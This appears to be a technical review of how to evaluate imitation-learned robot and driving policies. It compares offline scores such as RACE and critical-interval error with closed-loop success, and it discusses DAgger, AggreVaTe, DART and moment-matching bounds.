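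In a March 2026 snapshot of this test's public leaderboard, PDM-Closed had the top score, 56.6 out of 100. It is a rule-based planner that receives the true positions of the other cars. DrivoR, the best planner that works from sensor data, scored 54.5. Cao and colleagues show only that their score agrees with a simulator, so they don't claim that it predicts how a vehicle drives on real roads.

### Agreement between benchmarks, and its limits

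*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for planners tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA, with traffic that reacts to the car. For the eight planners with complete results, NAVSIM's PDM score and the Bench2Drive driving score had a rank correlation of 0.90. The planner with the highest PDM score, DriveSuprim, had a driving score of 83.0, compared with 89.2 for the best of the eight. This selection regret of about 6 points is about as large as the difference between two runs of the same planner.

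The paper reports a correlation of −0.36 for distance from the expert's path, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with seven planners. Recalculating it from the paper's table gives −0.14.

The collision part of the PDM score had a correlation of only 0.45 with the driving score, compared with 0.83 for progress. All eight planners had collision scores between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate with the driving score. SafeDrive had the best collision score and ranked third on the PDM score, but fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own description, slowness is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed under the rules used for these eight driving scores.

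The correlation of 0.90 among eight published systems may also partly reflect general progress. The systems differ in their cameras, network sizes and training data, and a team with a better network will tend to do better on both benchmarks. In Cowling's study, differences in the number of demonstrations similarly produced strong correlations, which vanished among policies trained on the same data. Nobody has yet run an equivalent check on these planners. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, treats scores of this kind as proxy evidence and recommends reporting at least one reactive closed-loop test alongside them.

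Wang and colleagues summarise a result from researchers at Waymo, the self-driving car company. Within a single family of models, open-loop loss and closed-loop failure rate fell together along a predictable curve as the models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold between different architectures. Cowling's results with a robot arm show much the same pattern on a far smaller scale. More demonstrations lowered the error and generally raised success within one kind of policy, but the policy with the lowest error overall hardly ever moved the arm.

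## Choosing a checkpoint from recorded demonstrations alone

Average action error gives every recorded frame the same weight, and it keeps falling as a policy copies harmless details more closely. Several research groups have proposed other scores for choosing between policies without measuring their success. Most of these scores need only recordings, but the one that did best in the largest early comparison also requires the policy to act.

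### Ten thousand agents without a reward

Hussenot and colleagues trained more than 10,000 agents on nine simulated tasks, five with walking or running robots and four with a robot hand. Some agents learned by behavioural cloning, and the others by one of two methods in which the agent also practises in the simulator. One of these methods, adversarial imitation, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's and rewards the agent when the classifier labels its behaviour as the expert's.

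For each method and task, they tried 100 combinations of hyperparameters. They then simulated an engineer who can try only 25 combinations and keeps the policy with the best proxy score, and looked up that policy's true reward. They repeated this 100 times for each of four proxies.

| Proxy | How to compute it | Needs rollouts? |
|---|---|---|
| Action error | Squared difference from the expert's actions at the expert's states | No |
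| State divergence | Distance between the states the policy reaches and those in the demonstrations | Yes |
| Support estimation | How unfamiliar the policy's states look to a network trained on the expert's | Yes |
| Learned return | Total reward under the reward function that the method itself learned | Yes |

State divergence here is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one set must move, on average, to match another set. Support estimation starts with two networks with random weights and trains one to reproduce the other's output on the expert's states. The networks then agree on states like the expert's but tend to disagree on others.

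State divergence worked best for all three methods. Using it to select both the learning method and the hyperparameters gave policies that scored about as well as the expert. Action error worked less well, though selecting by it still gave policies with at least 75% of the expert's score for some combinations of method and task. Support estimation worked well on the walking robots but not on the hand. Learned return usually did worse than action error. In adversarial imitation, the learned reward keeps changing during training, so returns from different points in training or different runs aren't comparable.

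Action error is also biased towards behavioural cloning when an engineer uses it to choose between learning methods. Behavioural cloning minimises action error directly, so it tends to have the lowest error even when another method does the task better.

Hussenot and colleagues also tried reusing hyperparameters from tasks with a known reward. With hyperparameters tuned on a simulated four-legged robot, behavioral cloning matched the expert at opening a door but reached only 49% of the expert's score at moving an object to a target. On average, choosing hyperparameters by state divergence on the task itself worked better than reusing them from another task.

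State divergence works because it measures covariate shift directly. It would detect the frozen arm in Cowling's study, whose rollout states all lie near the rest pose. The engineer doesn't need a reward to compute it, but she does need to run the arm, and then she can see whether it succeeded by looking in the basket. State divergence is therefore more useful when success is hard to judge by eye. It also requires a sensible distance between states, which is easy to define for joint angles but not for camera images.

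### Scoring only the moments that decide the task

In most manipulation tasks, the robot spends much of its time moving through free space, where many paths work equally well. *Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) computes action error only for the short stretches that determine whether the task succeeds.

An AI agent that can interpret images finds these stretches, with no examples from the task to guide it. It first scans the whole video of a demonstration, then looks at frames 0.1 to 0.25 seconds apart around each possible boundary. It marks three kinds of moment:

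- purposeful contact with an object, starting about 5 cm before the gripper touches it
- careful positioning within about 10 cm of a target
- visibly risky handling, such as carrying something that could easily fall

If the demonstrator needed several attempts at a grasp, only the last attempt counts. The agent leaves out idle time and ordinary movement between objects.

Huang and colleagues also try to score the commands the robot would execute. Many policies predict overlapping blocks of actions from successive images, so they produce several predictions for the same moment. If the robot will average these predictions (temporal ensembling), the scoring program averages them too. The program can instead apply real-time chunking, another common technique, which makes each new block continue smoothly from the last.

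The last step, dynamic time warping, allows for small differences in timing. It matches each predicted action â with a recorded action a up to w steps earlier or later, keeps the actions in order, and uses the matching P with the lowest average error:

$$\ell = \min_{P}\;\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\|\hat a_p-a_q\|^2,\qquad |p-q|\le w$$

A policy that closes the gripper one step late therefore gets little or no penalty. The final score is the median of these errors over all frames in the critical intervals.

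The main test used 27 checkpoints in simulation, with 240 rollouts each. They covered three architectures, with many variants of one. Critical-interval error had a rank correlation of −0.87 with success, compared with −0.61 for error over all frames (−1 is ideal). The checkpoint with the lowest error over all frames succeeded 10.8% of the time, while the one with the lowest critical-interval error had the highest success rate of the 27, at 53.3%. The all-frames baseline was also a median, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how the usual mean would have done.

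Most of the gain came from restricting the error to critical intervals, which by itself strengthened the correlation from −0.61 to −0.78. Averaging overlapping predictions and allowing for timing, without the intervals, strengthened it only to −0.69. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so the engineer could probably mark the grasps in her 25 held-out demonstrations by hand.

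In one group of five policies, which differed only in how much training data they had, error over all frames ranked success almost exactly backwards:

| Share of training data | Error, critical intervals (×10⁻³) | Error, all frames (×10⁻³) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.046 | 5.583 | 10.8% |
| 40% | 2.899 | 5.686 | 17.9% |
| 60% | 2.908 | 5.613 | 17.5% |
| 80% | 2.894 | 5.909 | 20.0% |
| 100% | 2.914 | 6.022 | 18.8% |

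The rank correlation with success was +0.90 for error over all frames and −0.70 for error over critical intervals. But four of the five policies had success rates between 17.5% and 20.0%, and with 240 rollouts each, those differences could easily be due to chance. Their critical-interval errors also differed by less than 1%. The table therefore shows only that the one clearly worse policy had the highest critical-interval error, despite having the lowest error over all frames.

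Both errors ranked five checkpoints from a single training run in the correct order of success rate. These checkpoints were easy to rank because success rose steadily from 7.5% to 27.5% during the run. Critical intervals helped more when the policies differed in architecture or training data.

The tests on a real arm were less conclusive. Huang and colleagues compared four policies on four tasks under two conditions, unfamiliar objects and unfamiliar surroundings, for eight comparisons in total. The policy with the lowest critical-interval error was the best in four of them, and the policy with the lowest error over all frames was the best in two, as many as random choice would get right on average. When the task was pulling out a charger in unfamiliar surroundings, the worst of the four policies had the lowest error on both measures. For that task and for folding a towel, different people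 recorded the training data and the held-out demonstrations, so a policy could score badly just for copying the style of the training data.

### Measuring whether an action is plausible

Policies with similar errors can produce very different kinds of action. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared flow policies, which are close relatives of diffusion policies, with policies that used the same networks but were trained on squared error. The two did about equally well on most of 28 benchmarks. Flow policies did better mainly on tasks that require precision, such as hanging up a tool, where they succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 58% for the squared-error policies.

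Pan and colleagues found little support for the common explanation that flow policies do better because they can represent several ways of doing a task. Replacing each sampled action with the average of 64 samples reduced success at hanging up the tool only from 80% to 76%. The flow policies could also do better without a lower validation loss. They stood out because, in unfamiliar situations, they kept to actions that resembled the expert's, a property that Pan and colleagues call manifold adherence.

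The off-manifold norm turns this property into a score. Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, who tested it on checkpoints, give the formula

$$\text{OMN}(a)=\|a-P_A(a)\|_2$$

A program computes it by finding recorded states similar to the current one and collecting the expert's actions there. P_A(a) is the closest match to the policy's action a that scaling and adding those expert actions can produce. The norm is the size of the difference between a and this match.

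Suppose that in similar states the expert moved the gripper 1 cm forward in one recording and 2 cm forward in another. A command to move 1.5 cm forward and 0.3 cm left has a norm of 0.3, because no combination of forward movements goes left. But commands to move 5 cm forward or to stay still both have a norm of zero, because the recorded actions can be scaled by any amount, including zero. A policy that never moves the robot would therefore get a perfect score if the robot's commands are movements or velocities.

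### RACE: how much variation successful demonstrations allow

Kim and colleagues' own score, RACE, estimates how much error is acceptable at each moment from how much the successful recordings vary there. For each recorded frame, it finds the most similar frames in the held-out set, using camera images and joint positions, and measures how much the expert's actions differ between them. A chosen percentile of those differences becomes the threshold η. If δ is the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, the score for that step is

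$$w=\exp\left(-\max\left(\frac{\delta}{\eta}-1,\;0\right)\right)$$

Any deviation within the threshold scores 1, so copying the expert more closely does not raise the score. Larger deviations reduce the score quickly. RACE then keeps a running product of the step scores and averages it over the demonstration. After a large mistake, all later frames count for less, because the policy would probably no longer be in the recorded states.

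This invented example compares two checkpoints at five moments from one held-out demonstration. The score covers only the gripper's position, with distances in millimetres.

| Moment | Threshold | A's error | A's score | A's running product | B's error | B's score | B's running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the ball | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearer the ball | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
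| Grasp | 2 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Lift | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Carry | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 6 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Average | | 2.4 | | 0.43 | 6.2 | | 0.85 |

A has the lower mean error because it copies the expert closely except at the grasp. Its error there is four times the threshold, so its RACE score is e⁻³, or 0.05. B is less accurate almost everywhere, but its grasp is good and it exceeds the threshold only once, by 20% in mid-air, so its RACE score is higher.

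The result depends on when a mistake happens. A's RACE score would be 0.05 if it made the same mistake at the first moment and 0.81 if it made it at the last, although either mistake could ruin the attempt. A RACE score therefore shows roughly how much of the demonstration a policy gets through before it goes seriously wrong, and doesn't estimate the success rate.

Real actions include rotations and finger movements as well as positions. RACE scores each of these G groups separately and combines the group scores w_g with

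$$p=-\ln\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}e^{-w_g}\right)$$

This is closer to an average than to the soft minimum Kim and colleagues describe. On an arm with seven joints scored separately, a policy that gets six right and one completely wrong at a given step still scores 0.78 for that step.

### How well RACE chooses

Kim and colleagues tested RACE on eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained ten policies per task, saved 12 checkpoints of each, and ran every checkpoint 200 times. They computed each score from ten successful trajectories. The table gives averages over the eight tasks, with the scores' signs chosen so that a correlation of 1 is ideal. It gives selection regret as a fraction of the difference in success rate between the best and worst checkpoints.

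| Score | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint ranked first | Best checkpoint in top five | Regret | Rank correlation with noisy rollouts as references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 44% | 95% | 8% | 0.78 |
| Off-manifold norm | 0.60 | 25% | 72% | 15% | 0.30 |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 31% | 75% | 24% | −0.47 |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 0% | 20% | 50% | 0.30 |

The last column replaces the held-out demonstrations with successful rollouts from another policy whose commands had random noise added. RACE lost little accuracy, but the correlation for validation loss became negative.

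Validation loss had a correlation of at least 0.77 on six of the eight tasks, but making coffee (−0.40) and sorting cans (−0.89) pulled down its average. RACE's lowest correlation was 0.59. Validation loss had lower regret than RACE on three tasks, including clearing up a drawer (1% against 17%). The main advantage of RACE with held-out demonstrations is that it did not do badly on any task. This matters because the engineer can't tell in advance whether validation loss will work on her task.

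Squared action error did worse than validation loss here, although Cowling recommends action error over loss for deciding when to stop training. So an engineer can't rely on either being better for every task.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Kim and colleagues used different RACE settings for each task, and the engineer has no success rates with which to choose them. With the same settings for all tasks, the average correlation over all types of reference fell from 0.80 to 0.69, and regret rose from 9% to 13.5%, though RACE still did much better than the other scores. Second, when rollouts without added noise served as references, the paper gives the same figures for RACE, to three decimal places, on sorting cans and on clearing up the drawer. This is probably a copying error, and it affects the averages for that type of reference.

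Kim and colleagues removed parts of RACE on four of the tasks and found that the thresholds mattered most. Using the same threshold in every state cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.42, while replacing the running product with a plain average cut it only to 0.63.

They also ran 1,800 rollouts on a real arm, 30 for each of ten checkpoints on six tasks. On three tasks with a diffusion policy, validation loss and squared error ranked the checkpoints roughly in reverse, while RACE ranked them in broadly the right order. On three tasks with π0.5, all the scores were at least moderately useful and RACE was the best. These tests also used settings specific to each task. Each task had 30 held-out demonstrations but only 20 for training, whereas an engineer would normally train on most of her recordings.

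A further experiment by Kim and colleagues tests the idea behind RACE directly. They took a policy that puts a lid on a box and added random noise to its commands, either a little throughout or more only while the robot aligned the lid. They chose the amounts so that average error changed equally, and ran each version from the same 50 starting positions.

| | Little noise throughout | More noise during alignment |
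|---|---|---|
| Change in success | −4 points | −40 points |
| Worsening in squared error | 2.46% | 2.47% |
| Worsening in off-manifold norm | 2.51% | 2.00% |
| Drop in RACE score | 1.42% | 52.69% |

The same increase in average error reduced success ten times as much when it occurred at the decisive moment. Only RACE reflected the difference. The experiment tested one policy on one task, and it favors RACE because RACE's thresholds are tightest where demonstrations agree, as they usually do during precise alignment.

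### Sixty-seven metrics on one connector

Scores are usually tested by the researchers who propose them, but Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) did not propose one in *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*. They tested 281 policies in about 1,700 trials with a real five-fingered hand that had to grasp a network cable's connector and plug it into a socket. They then calculated 67 offline metrics, including validation loss, many kinds of action error, measures of smoothness, and statistics of the policy network's internal features.

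With so many metrics, a few would correlate with success by chance. So Abbas and colleagues counted a correlation as reliable only if it covered at least ten checkpoints, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and kept its sign when they removed any single policy.

Five metrics passed, but only for 21 checkpoints of one policy type, iDP3, on the insertion half of the task. Their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80. All five describe the predicted movement, such as its length, speed or jerkiness, and they correlate so strongly with each other that they amount to one measure of smoothness. Policies whose predictions jittered from frame to frame hovered around the socket on the real robot. For the same checkpoints, validation loss correlated with success at +0.08. No metric predicted how often a policy would pick up the connector. Abbas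 and colleagues suggest that grasps fail at first contact, which replayed recordings can't reproduce.

The study's 67 metrics didn't include critical-interval error, RACE or the off-manifold norm, so the study doesn't refute them. They did include ten errors measured near the goal, which resemble critical-interval error, and none of those passed. The success rates were also noisy enough that they could hide a moderate correlation, since many policies had only about ten trials and clearly failing ones sometimes had only two or three.

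Smoothness is a risky criterion outside that group of checkpoints, because a policy that doesn't move has the shortest and smoothest path. The frozen policies in Cowling's study would score extremely well on smoothness.

### Comparing models before they learn the task

Xie, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Alignment*, propose a score for whether a model's internal features group situations the same way as the movements they require. The score doesn't use the policy's actions. A program feeds the model one image and the written instruction from each of many episodes in a public robot dataset. For every episode, it finds the ten others with the most similar features and the ten with the most similar recorded movements, then counts how many appear in both groups. If three do, the overlap is 0.3. The published score is a refined version of this overlap.

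Higher scores went with higher success in four sets of models:

| Models | Number | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Vision-language-action models | 12 | 0.72 |
| Vision-language models, before any robot training | 8 | 0.68 |
| Models built on video generators | 6 | 0.72 |
| Policies on real robots | 5 | 0.83 |

The second row is the most useful because it could help a team choose a model before training it for robotics. Scores on visual question answering, a more obvious way to choose, correlated at −0.15 with later success for the same eight models.

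The samples are small, though. Xie and colleagues use one-tailed significance tests, which count only positive correlations as evidence. With the more usual two-tailed test, only the first row would be significant at the 5% level. They also calculated the score for two-armed robots from recordings of a one-armed robot, expecting the correlation to disappear. It fell from 0.999 to 0.25, but they tested only three models. Nobody has yet shown that the score can rank checkpoints from a single training run, which is what the engineer needs.

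### What recordings leave out

RACE, critical-interval error and the off-manifold norm all score a policy's responses to recorded observations. The two learners in the earlier example of a drifting system gave identical commands in every recorded frame, so each metric would give both the same score, though only one learner stayed on course.

Recovery is missing for the same reason. RACE uses variation between demonstrations instead, on the assumption that a deviation is harmless if successful demonstrations differ by as much. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this can't establish whether a particular policy would recover. Deviations larger than that variation can also be harmless. If the demonstrator always lifted the ball to the same height out of habit, the threshold there would be tight, and RACE would penalise a policy for lifting it higher, even though that does no harm.

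These scores also undervalue solutions that don't appear in the demonstrations. If all 200 demonstrations approach the ball from the right, a policy that approaches from the left will have large errors during the approach, and probably during the grasp. Huang and colleagues list this among the limits of their method and add that the method suits short tasks better than long ones that depend on planning or memory.

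Critical-interval error also fails to detect an arm that never starts, because it leaves out the idle frames and the first movement, which involve neither contact nor precision. RACE would probably miss the fault too. Near the start of a demonstration, similar images are paired with both stillness and movement, so the threshold is wide enough to allow either. The engineer would still need Cowling's check on the opening commands.

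Within these limits, the evidence supports using offline scores to decide which checkpoints to run first. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the top five of 12 checkpoints by RACE included the best one 95% of the time, compared with 75% for validation loss and 42% for a random choice. At 20 rollouts of up to 30 seconds each, testing five checkpoints instead of 12 would cut the engineer's maximum time on the arm from two hours to 50 minutes. Choosing only the top-ranked checkpoint is much riskier, since RACE ranked the best one first less than half the time.

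The evidence for using these scores to compare different types of policy is weaker. Critical-interval error ranked three architectures correctly in simulation, but no metric in Abbas and colleagues' study worked across policy types. The engineer also can't determine from these scores whether her best checkpoint is good enough to use. For that, she needs rollouts or one of the methods that estimate success from simulators or logs.

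## Asking the expert about states the learner reaches

Offline scores cover only the recorded frames, so they can't show what a policy does after it drifts away from them. The direct way to find out is to run the policy, note the states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in each one. ε_π is the share of those states where the policy's action differed from the expert's. The engineer with the arm can't measure it without her expert.

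### DAgger

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the method of Ross and colleagues, builds these questions into training:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the engineer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs by itself while a computer records the states it visits.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the right action.
4. The engineer adds the labelled states to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
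5. She repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert may also take some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that shrinks each round. This helps because the early policies make many mistakes and visit states that a better policy would avoid.

The guarantee counts costs of 0 to 1 per step, as in the T²ε theorem. For the best policy in the sequence,

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

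As before, u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. ε_N is the lowest error that any single policy in the learner's class could achieve on the states collected over all N rounds. The last term doesn't grow with T.

Over 100 steps with an error rate of 1%, the main term allows an excess cost of 2 steps if u is 2 and 100 steps if u is 100. The T²ε bound allows 100 steps in both cases, so asking the expert improves the guarantee only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

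The theorem also assumes a strongly convex training loss, which neural networks don't have, and on the order of uT rounds. To estimate ε_π, an evaluator needs fresh rollouts of the final policy and new expert labels for them. The training error on the collected data isn't a substitute, because most of those states come from earlier policies.

Ross and colleagues needed 20 or fewer rounds of DAgger in their experiments. In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a person demonstrated how to steer on a track that floats in space. More laps of ordinary demonstrations didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and showed few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so cloned policies often got stuck against obstacles. Policies trained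 with DAgger learned to get free.

The advantage of asking the expert can disappear if the learner can copy the expert closely. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared DAgger with ordinary demonstrations on 100 random grid worlds. DAgger did better when the policy was a linear classifier, but with decision trees 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's performance at the same rate.

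### Why the expert may not be able to answer

Often only logs of the expert's behaviour are available. For example, nobody can ask the drivers in a public traffic dataset what they would have done if they had been two metres further to the left.

An available expert may still give poor labels, because in DAgger's simplest form they never feel the effect of the actions they suggest. Laskey and colleagues tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then taught the robot in two ways, in an order that varied between students. In one, the student gave 40 more controller demonstrations. In the other, the student watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and used a mouse to mark what it should have done. The policies trained only on controller demonstrations succeeded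 about 60% of the time, and those trained partly on the marked videos about 40%.

Five of the students also tried to reproduce their own controller commands with the mouse. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for extending the arm. Poor labels may not explain the whole gap in success, because the robot's own attempts also took it to places where it had to back up or change direction quickly, which is harder to learn.

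Bad labels distort evaluation too. Suppose the expert's labels differ in 10% of states from what the expert would really do. A perfect copy of the expert would then have a measured error rate of 10%. With T = 100 and u = 2, the bound would allow a loss of 20 steps, even though the true loss is zero.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that when control switches at random between a human expert and the policy, the expert feels a lag in the controls and steers differently. In their driving simulator, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as the policy took control more often. They suspect that the lag made the expert's labels worse.

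Collecting the states can also be dangerous. *DART* (Laskey, Lee et al., 2017) reports that on a simulated humanoid, the policies DAgger ran to collect data earned 80% less reward than the expert. A real robot running such policies could fall many times.

The expert may also see something the learner can't. Suppose a red ball hides the green one from both cameras, but the operator can see the green ball from across the table. The operator may then answer "left" for one set of images and "right" for an identical set. If each answer is correct half the time, every policy will disagree with the operator in about half of these cases. The learner's best response might be to move the arm to get a better view, but the operator never needs to do this and would mark it as a mistake.

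Song and colleagues also studied experts that had more information than their clones. In their theoretical model, random disturbances in the system can leave an error that no amount of training removes. In their experiments, which used both DAgger and ordinary cloning, copying the expert did worse relative to direct reinforcement learning as they added more motor noise. The expert trained for the target environment wasn't always the best one to copy. Training the expert with extra motor noise sometimes produced better clones, probably because its actions varied more smoothly with the state.

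Expert corrections can have the same fault they are meant to fix. Zeng and colleagues gave their furniture-building policies three rounds of corrections, which mostly fixed missed insertions and problems with screwing in the table leg. The policies still repeated alignment movements, because the expert's corrections also depended on a history that the policy couldn't see.

Finally, the learner may reach states that the expert never visits and that call for quite different behaviour. Laskey and colleagues (2016) simulated an object that was four times as heavy in one part of the workspace. The expert never went there when demonstrating, but DAgger's early policies did. The learner could represent only one linear rule, and DAgger fitted this rule to the expert's commands for both weights. DAgger never reached the expert's performance, while a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations did.

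### What demonstrations leave undecided

Without further assumptions, the engineer can't work out the expert's answers from the recordings, because two different experts could have produced the same recordings.

In the earlier system, x' = 1.2x + u, every demonstration starts at x = 0 with no disturbances. Expert A applies u = −1.2x and expert B always applies u = 0, so in the recordings both keep x at zero with a command of zero. A learner that always outputs u = 0.001 reaches an x of about 45 after 50 steps. In that state B would apply 0, almost exactly what the learner does, while A would apply about −54.

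Suppose commands count as matching when they differ by less than 0.01. Over the 50 steps, the learner disagrees with B 0% of the time and with A 88% of the time. Any estimate based on the recordings and the learner's rollouts must be the same whichever expert made the recordings, so it is wrong by at least 44 percentage points for one of them. In general, for any estimate e,

$$|e-\varepsilon_A| + |e-\varepsilon_B| \ge |\varepsilon_A-\varepsilon_B|$$

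where ε_A and ε_B are the learner's true rates of disagreement with the two experts. More demonstrations of the same kind don't help. More rollouts don't help either, since they show where the learner goes but not what the expert would do there.

An assumption about the expert can usefully narrow the range, but mainly close to the recorded states. If the engineer knows that the expert's command changes by at most 1.2 for each unit of x, then at x = 0.1 the command must lie between −0.12 and 0.12. At x = 45 the range is −54 to 54, which is too wide to help her much.

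The argument implies that she can have only limited knowledge of the learner's disagreement with the expert. She can still see in a rollout that x has diverged, just as she can see whether the ball is in the basket.

### Agreement in a hopeless state

Even when the expert's labels are perfect, a policy's agreement with them can be a misleading measure of task performance. If the arm knocks the ball off the table and out of reach, the operator may say that the arm should stay still. A policy that stays still agrees with the operator in every remaining frame, even though the attempt has failed.

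Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of driving beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert says to go straight, which is very easy to imitate. DAgger counts every disagreement with the expert equally, so it may learn to drive off the cliff immediately.

Here is an invented comparison of two learners on such a road, over 100 steps:

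| | Drives off the cliff at step 1 | Stays on the road but wobbles |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the expert | 1 | 10 |
| Error rate at its own states | 1% | 10% |
| Steps lost | 100 | 10 |

The learner that drives off the cliff has the lower error rate but loses ten times as much, so an evaluator who looked only at error rates would choose the wrong learner. The uTε bound still holds. Because u is 100 on this road, the bound on that learner's loss is 100 steps, which is exactly what it loses.

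### Labels that include the cost of a mistake

Ross and Bagnell's answer is AggreVaTe, which measures an action's long-run cost. The learner drives until a randomly chosen step and tries an action, then the expert drives to the end. The label is the total cost from that step on, called the cost-to-go. In the next round, the learner trains to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

Write Q(s,a) for the expected cost-to-go of action a in state s when the expert takes over afterwards. The proof of the uTε bound contains an exact equation for the learner's excess cost:

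$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_E)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi^t}\big[Q(s,\pi(s))-Q(s,\pi_E(s))\big]$$

Here d_π^t is the distribution of states that the learner reaches at step t. In the cliff example, the first learner's single mistake adds 100 to the cost-to-go, while each of the second learner's ten mistakes adds 1. The totals, 100 and 10, equal the number of steps each learner loses.

These labels are slow to collect because each one requires the expert to finish an attempt. For the engineer, 1,000 of them would take about five hours of arm time at 18 seconds per attempt, whereas with DAgger a single attempt can provide 535 labels. Someone also has to observe the costs, and an evaluator who can do that might as well let the policy finish its own attempts and measure its performance directly. The cost-to-go is more useful for identifying which mistakes hurt performance.

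The expert's cost-to-go can also mislead the learner when the expert is much more skilled. Ross and Bagnell imagine a choice between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safer one. The expert can drive the narrow road, so its cost-to-go there is low and the learner takes that road. If no policy in the learner's class can stay on the narrow road, the learner eventually falls off, though it could have driven the longer road safely.

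### Interventions and disturbed demonstrations

An expert can give better labels while in control. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the policy drives until a watching expert judges the situation unsafe. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the expert's actions during these recoveries go into the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method with a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. All three policies started from the same 10,000 expert labels and then received more over five rounds of training. In about 5,000 recorded samples of driving per method, the results were:

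| | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

These counts are too small to rank the methods, and Kelly and colleagues treat them only as a reason for more tests. In simulation, where they could test more, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods.

They also used the interventions to build a warning signal that works without the expert. They trained several networks on the same data, measured how much the networks' commands differed, and recorded this "doubt" whenever the expert took over. They set a threshold at the average doubt over the last quarter of interventions. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often per metre when it started in states above the threshold as when it started in states below it. The engineer could train several copies of her policy and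 measure doubt on the arm, but without interventions she would have to guess the threshold.

Intervention counts can be misleading because a nervous supervisor takes over more often than a relaxed one, and each takeover prevents the evaluator from seeing whether the policy would have recovered by itself.

DART adds random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The expert has to correct the resulting errors, so the recordings show how to return to the usual path. The noise should resemble the errors of the trained policy. Because that policy doesn't exist yet, DART trains a preliminary one, compares its commands with the expert's, adjusts the noise to match the differences, and collects more demonstrations.

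Laskey and colleagues (2017) prove a bound that also applies to evaluation. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss over an episode satisfies

$$\big|\text{loss on disturbed demonstrations}-\text{loss at its own states}\big|\le T\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

where KL measures how different the learner's trajectories are from the disturbed expert's. The closer the noise comes to the policy's own errors, the more the held-out loss reveals about its behaviour in use. The limit is loose, though. Even with a KL of only 0.02, the loss per step could differ by 0.1. The evaluator also can't calculate KL without knowing what the expert would do in the learner's states.

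On the simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection. Four people also used DART to teach a real robot to grasp objects in clutter, and the robot performed 62% better on average than with ordinary cloning. DART offers no advantage if the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data. The theory also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, which may not hold for people. The engineer's operator would have had to record these noisy demonstrations before leaving.

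### Comparing averages over whole rollouts

Another substitute compares what happens over whole rollouts, so nobody has to label individual actions. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call this moment matching. A moment is the average of some function f of state and action, such as the gripper's height or the distance between the gripper and the ball. If F is a set of functions that contains the true reward, then

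$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\le\max_{f\in F}\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\sum_t f(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

The inequality follows because the maximum is over a set of functions that includes the true reward. Demonstrations provide the expert's average, and rollouts provide the learner's.

Swamy and colleagues compare this with two methods that match moments of the action value, the total future reward expected after an action. In each row, ε is the largest remaining difference per step in the moments being matched, after scaling:

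| Moments matched | What they require | Loss in return, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rollouts | εT |
| Action values, at the expert's states | Demonstrations only | εT² |
| Action values, at the learner's states | Rollouts and an expert to ask | εHT |

H plays the same role here as u does in DAgger's bound.

The same mistake produces a larger ε when the moments come from rollouts, so the εT bound is less of an improvement over εT² than it looks. Reward moments are harder to match because they include the consequences of the mistake. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of driving off a cliff at the first of 100 steps and otherwise copies the expert perfectly. Its action error, averaged over the expert's states, is 0.0001, so T²ε gives an expected loss of 1 step. The share of time it spends at the bottom of the cliff is 0.01 on average, so εT also gives 1 step.

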